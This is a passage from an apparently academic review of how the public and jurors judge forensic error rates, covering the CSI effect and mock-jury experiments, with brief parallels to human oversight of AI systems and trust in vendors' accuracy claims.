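Judging whether any of these beliefs are mistaken requires knowing the true error rates. Koehler (2017), in *Forensics or Fauxrensics?*, argued that nobody knew them, because no disinterested researchers had conducted the appropriate studies in any forensic discipline. Results are now available from a number of tests in which the researchers knew the right answers, though their quality varies.

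Some of the best evidence on error rates comes from fingerprints. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which examiners declared a match for 0.68% of the pairs that came from different people and missed 7.88% of the true matches. Eldridge and Champod (2020) report similar rates for palm prints, with about 1% false positives and about 10% false negatives. Errors can be more common in difficult cases, such as close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different sources. Searches of large databases tend to turn up such prints, and Bowers (2020), in *Forensics*, cites a study of them in which the error rate was as high as 28%.

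For firearms, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which reviewed forensic methods for the White House in 2016, found only one properly designed study. It gave an error rate of 1 in 66, or about 1.5%, which is close to the 1% that some examiners typed in.

The error rate for handwriting comparison can depend on how decisions are counted. In one study, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same writer 114 times, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that the 3,713 decisions include inconclusive ones, and leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. He also objects that the study counted a wrong answer as an error only if the examiner was definite, so wrongly judging that two samples were "probably" by the same person did not count.

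Error rates in real cases may be higher than in these tests. Spellman and Quigley-McBride point out that test samples are often cleaner than crime-scene samples, and that examiners who recognise a test become more cautious about declaring a match. Ribeiro and colleagues found no proper experiment on how often contamination, mislabelling or misreading leads to a wrong DNA result.

Even with this uncertainty, the measured rates fall between the two sets of beliefs. The 3.1% error rate for handwriting is about 3,000 times Koehler's median for document examination and about a tenth of the 35% that Ribeiro's participants expected. The public looks far too trusting in Koehler's survey and much too sceptical in Ribeiro's, so a court that wanted to correct jurors' beliefs would not know whether to raise or lower their trust.

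Ribeiro and colleagues favour the second reading, at least for handwriting and fingerprints. The case is weak for fingerprints, because the 12% error rate that participants expected is not far off if missed matches count as errors.

The best evidence of misplaced trust concerns bite-mark analysis, which PCAST found clearly unreliable because of its high false positive rates. Ribeiro's participants estimated that forensic dentistry was 89% accurate, but they may have been thinking of identifying human remains from teeth. The Israeli questionnaire asked about bite marks specifically, and respondents considered them less error-prone than shoeprints or eyewitnesses. Because this finding is a comparison, it does not depend on how people translate beliefs into numbers. It also seems to reflect trust in forensic science in general more than knowledge of any one method.

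### What people believe about AI

There is less direct evidence about AI, and most of it concerns how people think AI makes decisions. In the first study in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people recruited online completed a sentence about how either a typical person or an AI makes decisions, using a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason". The average was 4.33 for a person and 8.35 for an AI. Because the scale forced a choice between feeling and reason, a second study had 101 people rate reliance on each separately. They still thought AI relied far more on reason and people relied somewhat more on feeling.

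Neither result is an estimate of accuracy, since a person can believe that an AI system decides entirely by reason but reasons from bad data. It would be odd to answer "feeling" about a machine, so the high score for AI may reflect the absence of emotion more than confidence in its logic. An overseer who believes that AI decides entirely by reason might still look for the wrong kind of error, expecting an AI agent to be free of bias and carelessness and never suspecting that it had invented a fact.

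Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper suggest that expectations vary with the task. People expect AI to do better at objective tasks than at subjective ones, and they think it is more intelligent than humans. They also doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes. Someone with this doubt has a good reason to abandon a system after one error, because they would expect it to make the same error again. This would explain the sharp loss of trust described in the perfect automation schema, even if people never expected the system to be perfect.

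Scores on the questionnaires for the machine heuristic and the perfect automation schema are not percentages, so researchers cannot compare them with a system's true error rate to tell whether a person trusts it too much. To measure calibration, researchers have to name a particular system and task and ask people how many outputs in a given number will be wrong.

### How well the answers predict decisions

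People's answers to questionnaires about forensic evidence predict some of their later judgements. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a scale for bias towards forensic evidence, with items such as "forensic evidence is enough to convict". People who scored higher on the items favouring the prosecution thought the DNA evidence in a mock trial was stronger. In another study, people who trusted DNA evidence more before the trial were more likely to find the defendant guilty.

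Evidence is mixed on whether people's attitudes to machines predict how they use them. In the annotation experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI made fewer corrections, but Dzindolet's students tended to disregard the automated aids they had praised. This may be partly because general attitudes are only weakly related to behaviour, while attitudes to the specific behaviour predict it better, a long-standing finding in psychology that Kaplan-Damary and colleagues cite. Asking overseers whether an agent's request to delete files needs checking should therefore predict their behaviour better than asking them whether AI is reliable.

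In the third study in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, participants played one round of the ultimatum game for money. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Accepting any offer therefore pays more than rejecting it, but people often reject unequal splits as unfair. Participants who thought they were facing an AI came closer to the profitable strategy, and their belief that AI is rational statistically accounted for the shift. But players can accept a low offer from a machine without thinking the machine is right, perhaps because the offer feels less insulting when no person made it.

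Stated error rates can also be a poor guide to what people would do. In the survey by Kaplan, Ling and Cuellar, nearly 40% of respondents thought forensic evidence was enough to convict even if other evidence suggested the defendant was not guilty. Respondents put the accuracy of DNA evidence at 83%, which could be read as a 17% chance of a false match. On that reading, a match would multiply the odds of guilt by about six. If the odds were 1 to 2 based on the other evidence, a match would raise them to only about 3 to 1, well short of the 10 to 1 that Blackstone's maxim requires.

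The people willing to convict may have given higher estimates of accuracy than the rest, or they may have given modest estimates and then ignored them. They may also have expected an error somewhere in the process without imagining that it could put the wrong person on trial. A survey that reports only averages cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to compare each person's stated error rate with their verdict.

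## Studies of television, news and advertising as sources of these beliefs

Few people have seen a forensic laboratory at work, so their impressions of how often laboratories err must come from elsewhere. Many prosecutors, judges and journalists point to television, especially *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, an American drama about forensic investigators that began in 2000. The National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008) reports that 30 million people watched the show on one night in 2006. If a drama can persuade jurors that laboratories almost never err, then films, news reports and advertising might persuade people that AI almost never errs.

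### Several claims under one name

The phrase "CSI effect" seems to have entered common use in late 2002, after *Time* magazine described "a growing public expectation that police labs can do everything TV labs can". In *Should Judges Worry About the 'CSI Effect'?*, Cole and Dioso-Villa found 56 newspaper and magazine articles from 2005 that mentioned it and 78 from 2006, the peak year. Most of the coverage relied on anecdotes. When a jury acquitted the actor Robert Blake of murdering his wife, the district attorney called the jurors "incredibly stupid", and the case became the best-known example of the effect. But Blake had tested negative for gunshot residue, and the law professor Laurie Levenson thought the jurors had grounds for reasonable doubt.

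Journalists used the phrase "CSI effect" for at least six different claims, including that criminals learn from television to wear gloves and that students are flocking to forensic science courses. Three of the claims concern trials. Prosecutors complained that jurors who watch *CSI* demand more forensic evidence and acquit when they don't get it. Some defence lawyers complained that these jurors give too much credit to the forensic evidence they do get. The third claim is that prosecutors have changed how they run trials because they believe television has influenced jurors, whether or not it has.

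Only the defence lawyers' complaint is directly about belief in infallibility. A juror who demands DNA evidence may have no opinion about how often DNA tests are wrong, but may assume that investigators can nearly always find some DNA to test. That assumption can still distort a verdict, because it leads the juror to treat the absence of DNA as evidence of innocence.

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 20 to 1, and an innocent defendant's DNA would certainly not be found. A juror who thinks investigators find the culprit's DNA in 90% of cases should give its absence a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1. If investigators really find it in only 20% of cases, the ratio is 0.8 and the odds should fall only to 16 to 1. Blackstone's maxim implies a threshold for conviction of 10 to 1, so the juror would acquit someone whom the evidence was strong enough to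 convict.

The two complaints about jurors began as lawyers' impressions of their own trials. Researchers who later tested them drew mostly on cultivation theory, which the communication scholars George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in 1976. It holds that repeated exposure to television gradually shapes what people think the world is like, so heavier viewers hold beliefs closer to what it shows. In *Investigating the 'CSI Effect' Effect*, Cole and Dioso-Villa describe the allegation that jurors confuse *CSI*'s idealised portrayal of forensic science with what real laboratories can do.

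The theory predicts that beliefs should vary with how much people watch, which is why most research on the CSI effect compares viewers with non-viewers. It doesn't predict whether watching makes convictions more or less likely overall, because someone used to seeing laboratories solve the case might acquit when there is no laboratory result and convict when there is one.

### What summoned jurors expected and how they would vote

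Shelton, Kim and Barak (2006) made this comparison in *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence*. Donald Shelton was a judge in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and Kim and Barak were criminologists. In the summer of 2006, they surveyed 1,027 people summoned for jury duty in the county, before any of them went to a courtroom.

Respondents first said what evidence they expected the prosecution to present in seven kinds of case. Almost half (46%) expected some scientific evidence in every criminal case, and the share rose to 74% for murder and 73% for rape. Their expectations mostly suited the crime. For example, 73% expected DNA evidence in a rape case but only 12% in a theft case, and 71% expected fingerprints after a break-in. But 22% expected DNA evidence and 32% expected ballistics or other firearms evidence in every criminal case, although many crimes involve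 neither body fluids nor guns.

The overall figures are hard to interpret, because only 49% of respondents expected "scientific evidence of some kind" after a break-in, while 71% expected fingerprints. Many apparently didn't think of fingerprints as scientific, or didn't try to keep their answers consistent. The share who expected some sort of forensic result in every case may therefore be higher than the 46% who expected scientific evidence.

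Shelton and colleagues counted the 42% of respondents who watched *CSI* at least "on occasion" as viewers. Viewers had higher average expectations than non-viewers in 43 of the 49 combinations of crime and evidence, including for victim testimony and circumstantial evidence. The widest gap was for circumstantial evidence in "every criminal case", where viewers averaged 0.53 and non-viewers 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. For scientific evidence in every case, the averages were 0.20 and 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A drama about laboratories should have had its largest effect on expectations of laboratory evidence, so the differences may arise because viewers are more interested in criminal cases generally, or more inclined to tick "yes".

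Respondents then read the reasonable doubt instruction that Michigan judges give juries and said how they would probably vote in 13 scenarios. The table shows their answers for cases in which the prosecution had no scientific evidence. In each scenario, roughly half said they were not sure what they would do.

| Case | Convict on witness testimony | Acquit on witness testimony | Acquit on circumstantial evidence |
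|---|---|---|---|
| Any criminal case | 21% | 16% | 42% |
| Murder | 32% | 17% | 40% |
| Physical assault | 42% | 12% | 34% |
| Rape | 14% | 26% | Not asked |

Many people who expected scientific evidence were evidently willing to convict without it if there were witnesses. Shelton and colleagues conclude that jurors demand scientific evidence in rape cases and in cases that depend on circumstantial evidence. But respondents never judged the same case with scientific evidence added, so the survey can't show how much its absence mattered. Respondents may instead have distrusted anything described as "circumstantial". The testimony was also weaker in the rape scenario, which mentioned only the alleged victim, than in the murder scenario, which had an eyewitness and other witnesses. Most rape trials are about whether there was consent, which a DNA match can't settle.

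In all 13 scenarios, *CSI* viewers leaned slightly further towards conviction than non-viewers, the opposite of what prosecutors had complained about. The gaps were at most 0.09 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only the gap for rape cases without DNA evidence was statistically significant at the 5% level, and one such result is about what chance would produce in 13 comparisons. In a later summary for the National Institute of Justice, Shelton reported this result the wrong way round, writing that viewers were less likely to convict, which gives the prosecutors' complaint some support that it doesn't have in the original data.

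Shelton and colleagues attribute the high expectations to a "tech effect" instead. They argue that computers, the internet and discoveries such as the mapping of the human genome have led people to expect more of science, whether or not they watch crime dramas. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The researchers didn't measure exposure to technology, and a survey from a single summer can't show that expectations had risen.

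Cole and Dioso-Villa point out that jurors *should* expect more from forensic science as it improves, so a tech effect threatens justice only if expectations rise faster than the technology warrants. This makes any media effect harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how much jurors' expectations would have risen without television.

Shelton's team later combined the explanations in *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication*, which proposes that the tech effect, the myth of the CSI effect and crime news may together influence jurors. If ideas from *CSI* also reach people through the news, non-viewers will have absorbed some of them. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would then underestimate the programme's influence, and could miss it entirely.

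### Whether viewers trust forensic evidence too much

Comparisons of viewers and non-viewers can also find differences that television didn't cause. In the Michigan survey, 49% of people whose education ended with high school watched *CSI*, compared with 34% of those with postgraduate education. Women and political moderates were more likely to watch it too. Any of these characteristics might affect how people judge a case, and the comparisons of average answers did not adjust for them. *CSI* viewers also tended to watch *Law & Order* and *Cold Case*, so their answers can't be traced to one programme.

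People who watched more forensic dramas also thought them more accurate, with a correlation of 0.33. Watching may make the programmes more convincing, but people who find them convincing may also choose to watch more. The correlation is modest, so how much someone watches poorly predicts how accurate they think the programmes are. Fewer than one in four respondents watched *CSI* often or regularly, so the survey's comparison was not a strong test of cultivation theory, which is mainly about heavy viewers.

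Studies of whether viewers overvalue forensic evidence have the same weaknesses, and their results conflict. Cole and Dioso-Villa describe an experiment by N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks in which 48 students read a mock trial transcript. The main evidence was a hair from the crime scene, and a forensic scientist overstated how strongly it implicated the defendant. *CSI* viewers thought they understood forensic science better than non-viewers did, but they were more critical of the hair evidence. In Gwen Jenkins's study of 140 students, viewers were also more sensitive to possible flaws in a forensic test.

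Viewers can be sceptical about hair comparison and still have great faith in DNA. Schweitzer and Saks suggest that viewers had come to expect high-tech methods and were unimpressed by a scientist with a microscope. *CSI* may instead have made them better judges of evidence, since the testimony really was exaggerated. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving viewers equally exaggerated testimony about DNA, which better judges of evidence should also criticise.

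*The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors* (2020) comes closer to such a test. In this experiment, 178 students read about a break-in in which DNA evidence pointed to guilt, pointed to innocence, or was absent. Before deliberating, heavy viewers of crime drama gave lower ratings of guilt than other students when DNA evidence was absent or favoured the defendant. The lower ratings without DNA evidence fit the prosecutors' complaint, and the lower ratings when it favoured the defendant suggest that heavy viewers put more weight on DNA. But a general reluctance to think the defendant guilty would explain both results, and heavy viewers' verdicts did not differ from other students'.

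Some Australian research does support an effect. *CSI effects on jury reasoning and verdicts* reports that the jurors "most conditioned" by watching *CSI* convicted more often, as the defence lawyers feared. In a second study from the same project, regular viewers rated interactive visual evidence as more important than other people did. The Australian Psychological Society describes an experiment in which frequent viewers of crime shows more strongly expected a homicide trial to include forensic evidence.

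There is little sign that television leads people to believe forensic science is infallible. Kiara Okita surveyed more than 1,200 Canadians and found that *CSI* viewers and non-viewers rated the accuracy of forensic science similarly. Where they differed, non-viewers sometimes thought it more accurate. On average, respondents placed it between "usually accurate" and "accurate", below the top of the scale. The Australians surveyed by Ribeiro and colleagues also gave lower estimates of accuracy than the literature on the CSI effect would suggest.

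Jurors can put too much trust in forensic evidence for reasons unrelated to television. The Australian Psychological Society also cites interviews with jurors from real trials involving DNA evidence, who gave the experts' testimony too much weight. It calls this the "white coat effect", which suggests that an expert's authority may be enough on its own to impress jurors.

Randomly assigning people to watch crime dramas would remove the differences in education and interest between viewers and non-viewers. But cultivation theory is about years of repeated viewing, which a single evening couldn't reproduce. The theory might still be right if the experiment found no effect, and any effect it did find might fade before the viewer served on a jury.

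### Whether acquittals rose

If television made jurors acquit defendants they would once have convicted, acquittals should have become more common after *CSI* began. Cole and Dioso-Villa asked every American state for data on jury verdicts. Eight, including California, Florida, New York and Texas, could supply acquittal rates for felony trials from both before and after 2000. The researchers also included the federal courts.

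They first treated each jurisdiction's acquittal rate in each year as one observation, which gave them 132 observations between 1986 and 2008. Rates after 2000 were not significantly different from earlier ones. They also found no significant difference when they moved the dividing line to 2001, 2002 or 2003 to allow time for *CSI* to have an effect. This method gives a year of trials in Vermont as much weight as a year in California, so they also ran an analysis that counted each trial separately. In that analysis, acquittals were significantly more common after 2001 and after 2002 than before *CSI*, but not after 2003.

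The temporary rise is weak evidence for the prosecutors' complaint. Acquittals had already begun to increase in the late 1990s, and when Cole and Dioso-Villa compared later years with 2000 alone, the increase disappeared. Because Florida juries acquit more often than Californian ones, the pooled acquittal rate would also rise if Florida's share of the trials grew, even if no jury changed its behaviour. In the federal courts, the acquittal rate fell to 11% in 2005 and stayed there for three years.

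A stable acquittal rate doesn't rule out an effect on certain trials. Suppose juries acquit in 20% of trials and one trial in ten has no forensic evidence. If television raised the acquittal rate in those trials from 20% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. The overall rate could also stay the same because prosecutors had stopped bringing their weakest cases, or because extra convictions in trials with forensic evidence offset extra acquittals in trials without it. The data do make a large change across all trials unlikely, and that is what many press reports had described.

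### Lawyers who act on the belief

There is much better evidence that belief in the CSI effect changed how lawyers behave. In 2005 the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, published a study in which it declared that *CSI* had a real impact on justice. The office admitted that verdicts had not noticeably changed, but it had found that prosecutors were taking more steps to stop jurors from relying on expectations formed by television. Cole and Dioso-Villa call this kind of argument "hypothesis swapping" because it presents evidence about lawyers as if it were evidence about jurors.

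Surveys in which lawyers and judges say that *CSI* influences jurors have a similar flaw. A prosecutor who has just lost a case cannot easily tell whether the jury watched too much television or the evidence was weak, and has a reason to prefer blaming television.

Lawyers and judges have nevertheless acted on the belief. Some lawyers ask potential jurors whether they watch *CSI*, and prosecutors call witnesses to explain why there is no forensic evidence. A technician might testify that the police dusted for fingerprints and found none. Ohio added a reference to *CSI* to its standard jury instructions, and a Baltimore judge wrote an instruction telling jurors that the state doesn't need scientific evidence to prove its case.

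These measures can themselves distort verdicts. In one mock-trial study of drug-facilitated sexual assault, tests had found no drug, which should have counted at least slightly in the defendant's favour, but testimony explaining the negative result "completely negated" its effect on participants. Measures meant to stop jurors from overvaluing missing evidence could therefore make them disregard it, and the research on verdicts gives little reason to think most jurors needed such measures.

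### What could play the same part for AI

People also see AI in films, news reports and advertisements, but overseers, unlike jurors, have evidence from using the system themselves. A worker who has seen an AI agent ruin a spreadsheet no longer has to rely on what a film or brochure suggested, but this helps only with errors the worker notices.

Cole and Dioso-Villa's point about rising expectations also applies to AI. AI systems have improved quickly, so people who trust them more than they did a few years ago may be responding accurately to that improvement. To blame the media for excessive trust, researchers would need to compare what people believe about the system they use with its error rate.

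Advertising, unlike drama, can give people a specific number. In the earlier example of an overseer deciding whether to inspect outputs, checking was worthwhile if more than 0.4% of them were wrong. If the overseer believes a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy, which implies an error rate of 0.1%, they should stop checking. But if the vendor measured that figure on tidy test documents and 2% of the outputs on the overseer's own documents are wrong, checking is still worthwhile. One claim in a brochure could then do as much damage as cultivation theory expects from years of television.

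Even a true claim can mislead. Suppose an AI agent is clearing a folder in which one file in 100 is worth keeping. If it labels every file as safe to delete, it is 99% accurate but wrong about every file worth keeping. The overseer needs to know what share of the valuable files the agent would delete, which the accuracy figure does not show.

An experiment could randomly assign people to see a vendor's claim, a news report or neutral information, and then have them all oversee the same system. This would be better than comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't, which would repeat the main weakness of the *CSI* research, since AI enthusiasts probably read more of that news. Researchers could ask participants what error rate they expect and record how often they check, how many errors they miss and how many correct outputs they reject. The last three measurements are necessary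 because people in the Michigan survey who expected more evidence did not vote very differently when they didn't get it.

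## Mock-jury experiments on the weight given to forensic and algorithmic evidence

In a mock-jury experiment, participants read or watch the same simulated trial except for one feature, such as the rarity of a DNA profile or whether an algorithm helped with the analysis. Researchers randomly assign each person to a version. Participants then give a verdict, an estimate of the chance of guilt, or both. If the groups' answers differ by more than luck would explain, the feature caused the difference.

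Verdicts are a more realistic measure than estimates of the probability of guilt, but they miss many changes in belief. A juror whose estimate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 after hearing of a match will still vote to acquit. Researchers can detect such changes by asking for an estimate before and after the forensic evidence, and can then calculate how much weight the juror gave the evidence. A juror who puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 100 before hearing of the match and at even afterwards has treated the match as having a likelihood ratio of 100. Whether that is too much depends on how often such matches are wrong, and experimenters have made very different assumptions about that.

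### DNA and shoeprints

In 1970 the legal scholars Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley argued that jurors would give forensic evidence too little weight unless someone taught them to use Bayes' theorem. Laurence Tribe replied that jurors might mistake the probability of a coincidental match for the probability that the defendant was innocent. His arguments led the Minnesota Supreme Court to bar such statistics for a time. Most early experiments supported Finkelstein and Fairley. Mock jurors correctly gave more weight to rarer characteristics, but less than the researchers calculated they should.

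Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, found two faults in those experiments. The early studies calculated the correct answer as if forensic evidence were free of error, so jurors who sensibly allowed for mistakes looked too cautious. Later studies corrected this but still asked for the chance of guilt as a percentage, and hardly any answer on that scale would count as giving a strong match too much weight. If a juror puts the chance of guilt at 20% and then hears about a match with a likelihood ratio of a million, the correct answer is 99.9996%. A juror who says 99% has apparently treated the likelihood ratio as only about 400.

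Thompson and colleagues ran two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool. The jury pool members considered a DNA profile that only one person in a trillion would share. The researchers varied the probability that the laboratory would falsely report a match. When that probability was higher, estimates of guilt were lower and guilty verdicts were less common. On average, the estimates were close to what Bayes' theorem required, but mock jurors gave the match too much weight when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match.

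That exception covers much ordinary DNA evidence, in which laboratory error is the main risk and limits how much even the rarest profile can prove. A juror impressed by the one-in-a-trillion figure will give the match far more weight than that limit allows. These mock jurors' estimates responded to the laboratory's error rate, so they did not think it infallible, but they still gave the match more weight than the error rate justified.

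Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, compared DNA evidence with shoeprint evidence. They recruited 541 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read about Brian Kelly, whom police suspected of a sexual assault in the victim's home. Someone had seen him nearby, but he did not fit the victim's description and had a credible alibi. Participants first read that laboratory tests were inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty. They then had to suppose that the tests had linked Kelly to the scene through either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on a waxed floor.

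A forensic expert described the strength of the match as a random match probability (1 in 100 or 1 in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million), or a verbal phrase ("moderate support" or "very strong support"). He admitted that these descriptions accounted only for a coincidental match, and that a laboratory error or planted evidence could also incriminate an innocent man.

The conviction rate rose to 24.1% with DNA but only 9.9% with a shoeprint, although the expert described them as equally strong. Half of the participants estimated the chance of guilt on a scale where each step changed the odds by a factor of about ten. DNA raised their estimates by an average of 2.1 steps and shoeprints by 0.9, so they treated DNA as if its likelihood ratio were roughly 100 and shoeprints as if it were roughly 10. Evidence that the expert called very strong raised their estimates by only about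 two steps, although a likelihood ratio of a million would justify six.

Stopping four steps short need not be a mistake, because participants had their own views about how the evidence could be wrong. They estimated the chances that coincidence, laboratory error or a frame-up would incriminate an innocent man. Thompson and Newman put these estimates into Bayes' theorem, in effect adding the risk of a frame-up to the usual formula, and calculated how far each person should have moved. For DNA, participants moved about as far as their estimates required, but they gave shoeprints only about a thirtieth of the weight their estimates implied.

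The result for DNA is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from people giving the evidence 1.6 times the weight it deserved to giving it only a seventh of that weight. The comparison also tests only whether people's conclusions follow from their beliefs, so someone who wrongly believes that laboratories never err could still pass.

Some of the participants' beliefs about the evidence seem to have been inflated. When the expert put the chance of a coincidental DNA match at 1 in 100, participants' average estimate was slightly below 1 in 1,000, which made the evidence seem stronger than he had said. But with shoeprints, they thought a coincidence was more likely than he had said. Participants also gave lower estimates of laboratory error when the match was rarer, even though the expert had told them that his figures did not include it.

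As in the surveys of error rates, the response format had a large effect. The other half of the participants typed how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Their median change was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, although their own estimates of error implied about 98. Most typed numbers with one or two digits. Used alone, this measure would have suggested that jurors drastically undervalue even DNA. Thompson and Newman think the scale with steps is more accurate, but acknowledge that it may encourage exaggerated answers. Their finding that DNA carried more weight than shoeprints is better supported, because both measures showed it.

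One proposed explanation is that jurors consider a technique's credibility as well as its risk of error. Jurors have heard on television and in the news about DNA helping to convict the guilty and free the innocent, while few know much about shoeprint comparison. If so, DNA's reputation does not lead jurors to give it more weight than its error rate justifies, but they give techniques without a reputation less weight than they should. The experiment did not measure credibility, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the data. It also fits an experiment described by CSAFE, an American research center for forensic statistics, in which fingerprints persuaded people more than voice comparison did. Jurors might therefore also give an unfamiliar AI system less weight than its error rate justifies.

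People from a real jury pool were not especially credulous about DNA evidence either. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Dann and colleagues had 480 of them watch a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and which identifies individuals less precisely than a standard DNA profile. The prosecution emphasised that the test would exclude 99.98% of people, which leaves one in 5,000. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007) reports that this figure did not overwhelm the jurors, and that they made more reasoning errors in favour of the defence than the prosecution.

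### Fallacies that push in opposite directions

Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6.0 out of 7 on average, but most accepted at least one false interpretation of the expert's testimony.

The source probability error, which is closely related to the false positive fallacy, is mistaking the random match probability for the chance that somebody else left the sample. Suppose a juror thinks the chance that Kelly is guilty is 1 in 1,000, and then learns that his DNA matches a profile shared by one person in 100. The odds of guilt should rise to only about 1 to 10, even if the laboratory never errs. A juror who makes the error instead concludes that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the DNA came from anyone else, and so is 99% sure it is Kelly's, regardless of his alibi and the victim's description.

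The defence attorney's fallacy leads to the opposite conclusion. In a city of a million people, 10,000 would share the profile, so a juror may decide that the match is weak evidence against any one of them. But the match also rules out the other 990,000, so it multiplies the odds that Kelly is guilty by about 100.

Sixty-four per cent of participants accepted a statement containing the source probability error, 49 per cent accepted one containing the defence attorney's fallacy, and many accepted both.

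| Fallacies accepted | Participants | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source probability error only | 192 | 32% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy only | 97 | 3% |
| Both | 152 | 5% |
| Neither | 66 | 15% |

People who made only the source probability error convicted about twice as often as those who made neither mistake, but participants judged the statements after giving their verdicts and may have chosen interpretations that justified them. The low conviction rate among people who accepted both fallacies suggests that the defence attorney's fallacy usually has more influence on the verdict when a juror believes both. Jurors can therefore give a match the correct weight on average even when some greatly overvalue it and others almost ignore it.

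The expert's wording affected how often people made the source probability error. Of those who heard a likelihood ratio, 86% made the error, compared with 78% of those who heard a random match probability and only 26% of those who heard a verbal phrase. Participants tended to accept a false statement when it sounded like what the expert had said. Thompson's *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence* reports a similar problem with voice comparison, where more people accepted a false interpretation of a likelihood ratio (80%) than the correct one (72%).

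British forensic guidelines recommend describing a likelihood ratio between 1 and 10 as "weak or limited" support. Any ratio above 1 should make guilt seem at least slightly more likely. If the odds of guilt are 1 to 10, for example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 should raise them to 1 to 2. But according to Thompson and Newman, Kristy Martire's research group found in 2013 and 2014 that some people lowered their estimates of guilt after hearing that forensic evidence weakly supported the prosecution. The group called this the weak evidence effect.

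Mock jurors may have heard "weak support" as a criticism of the prosecution's case. They may also have assumed that a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it, which would be reasonable in some trials. Thompson and Newman never had their expert call the evidence weak, but about 7% of participants still thought the defendant less likely to be guilty after the incriminating result. This was more common with moderate evidence (9.9%) than with very strong evidence (3.7%), which suggests that people were partly reacting to evidence weaker than they expected from a laboratory.

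### When a machine supplies the evidence

In Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, 569 Americans recruited online read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the crime scene and a gun police had found in a car. Depending on the version, a firearms examiner testified that the bullet came from the gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. For just under half of the participants, the examiner also reported the result of an algorithm that compares scratches on bullets and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and one of its developers then explained how it worked.

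In Rogers and Vanderplas's mock-jury experiment, participants' judgments depended heavily on the examiner's conclusion and very little on the algorithm. When the examiner declared a match, 62% of participants voted to convict, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% when the examiner ruled the gun out. Estimates of the probability that the gun had fired the bullet hardly depended on whether the algorithm had confirmed the examiner's opinion. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people might mistake a similarity score of 0.989 for a 98.9% chance of guilt, but found no sign that participants did.

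Participants also rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison on a seven-point scale, and 89% chose one of the top two answers. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression. If nearly everyone already thinks the evidence is extremely reliable, the ratings cannot show whether an algorithm makes it more convincing. A persuasive second opinion could still have raised the probability estimates, because participants who heard about a match but would not convict put the chance that the gun had been used at 76% on average.

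However, the experiment did not compare an algorithm with a human examiner, because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner and no participant read about an algorithm working alone. Participants said they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's comparison, and those who read about it were slightly less likely to call firearms evidence "extremely reliable". Most participants put their faith in the human examiner, whose field is far from error-free.

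Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues on FRStat, a fingerprint program that calculates how much more probable the observed similarity is if two prints come from the same source than if they come from different sources. The stated likelihood ratio varied from 10 to 100,000, but people's estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly. If they gave the right weight to a ratio of 100,000, they gave about 10,000 times too much to a ratio of 10. They may have heard only that the prints matched and ignored the number. Springer describes similar findings for human testimony, where the wording an expert used to declare a match had little effect on guilty verdicts. People who treat every match alike will be most wrong about the weakest ones, whether or not they think the technology is infallible.

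Other experiments have tested AI as an adviser on sentencing. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, ran two online experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help to decide sentences. The experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants, of whom 787 and 860 remained after attention checks. Each participant read about a murder case in which an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI trained on case law recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. Participants gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

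The researchers expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy, but participants favoured neither adviser. The facts of the case affected their answers much more. In the first experiment, the average answer was 3.4 when a woman had killed a violent husband and 5.2 when she had killed a husband whose chronic illness she was tired of. In the second, it was 3.6 for a man whose terminally ill mother had wanted to die and 6.0 for one who resented his mother's pressure to leave home.

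Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to see whether the experiments had failed to detect a preference. In the first experiment, swapping the two advisers changed the average answer by 0.04 points, and Xie could rule out even a small effect by the usual statistical standard. The second was inconclusive, with a difference of 0.24 points toward the AI's advice.

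Participants may have ignored both the judge and the AI, so the results don't show that they trusted the two equally. The two advisers always disagreed, and no group decided without advice, so the experiments cannot show whether either recommendation had an influence. Sentencing decisions also have no correct answer that a machine could get wrong. The results are little evidence of whether people would believe an AI that identified a suspect, but they do count against a general tendency to obey machines.

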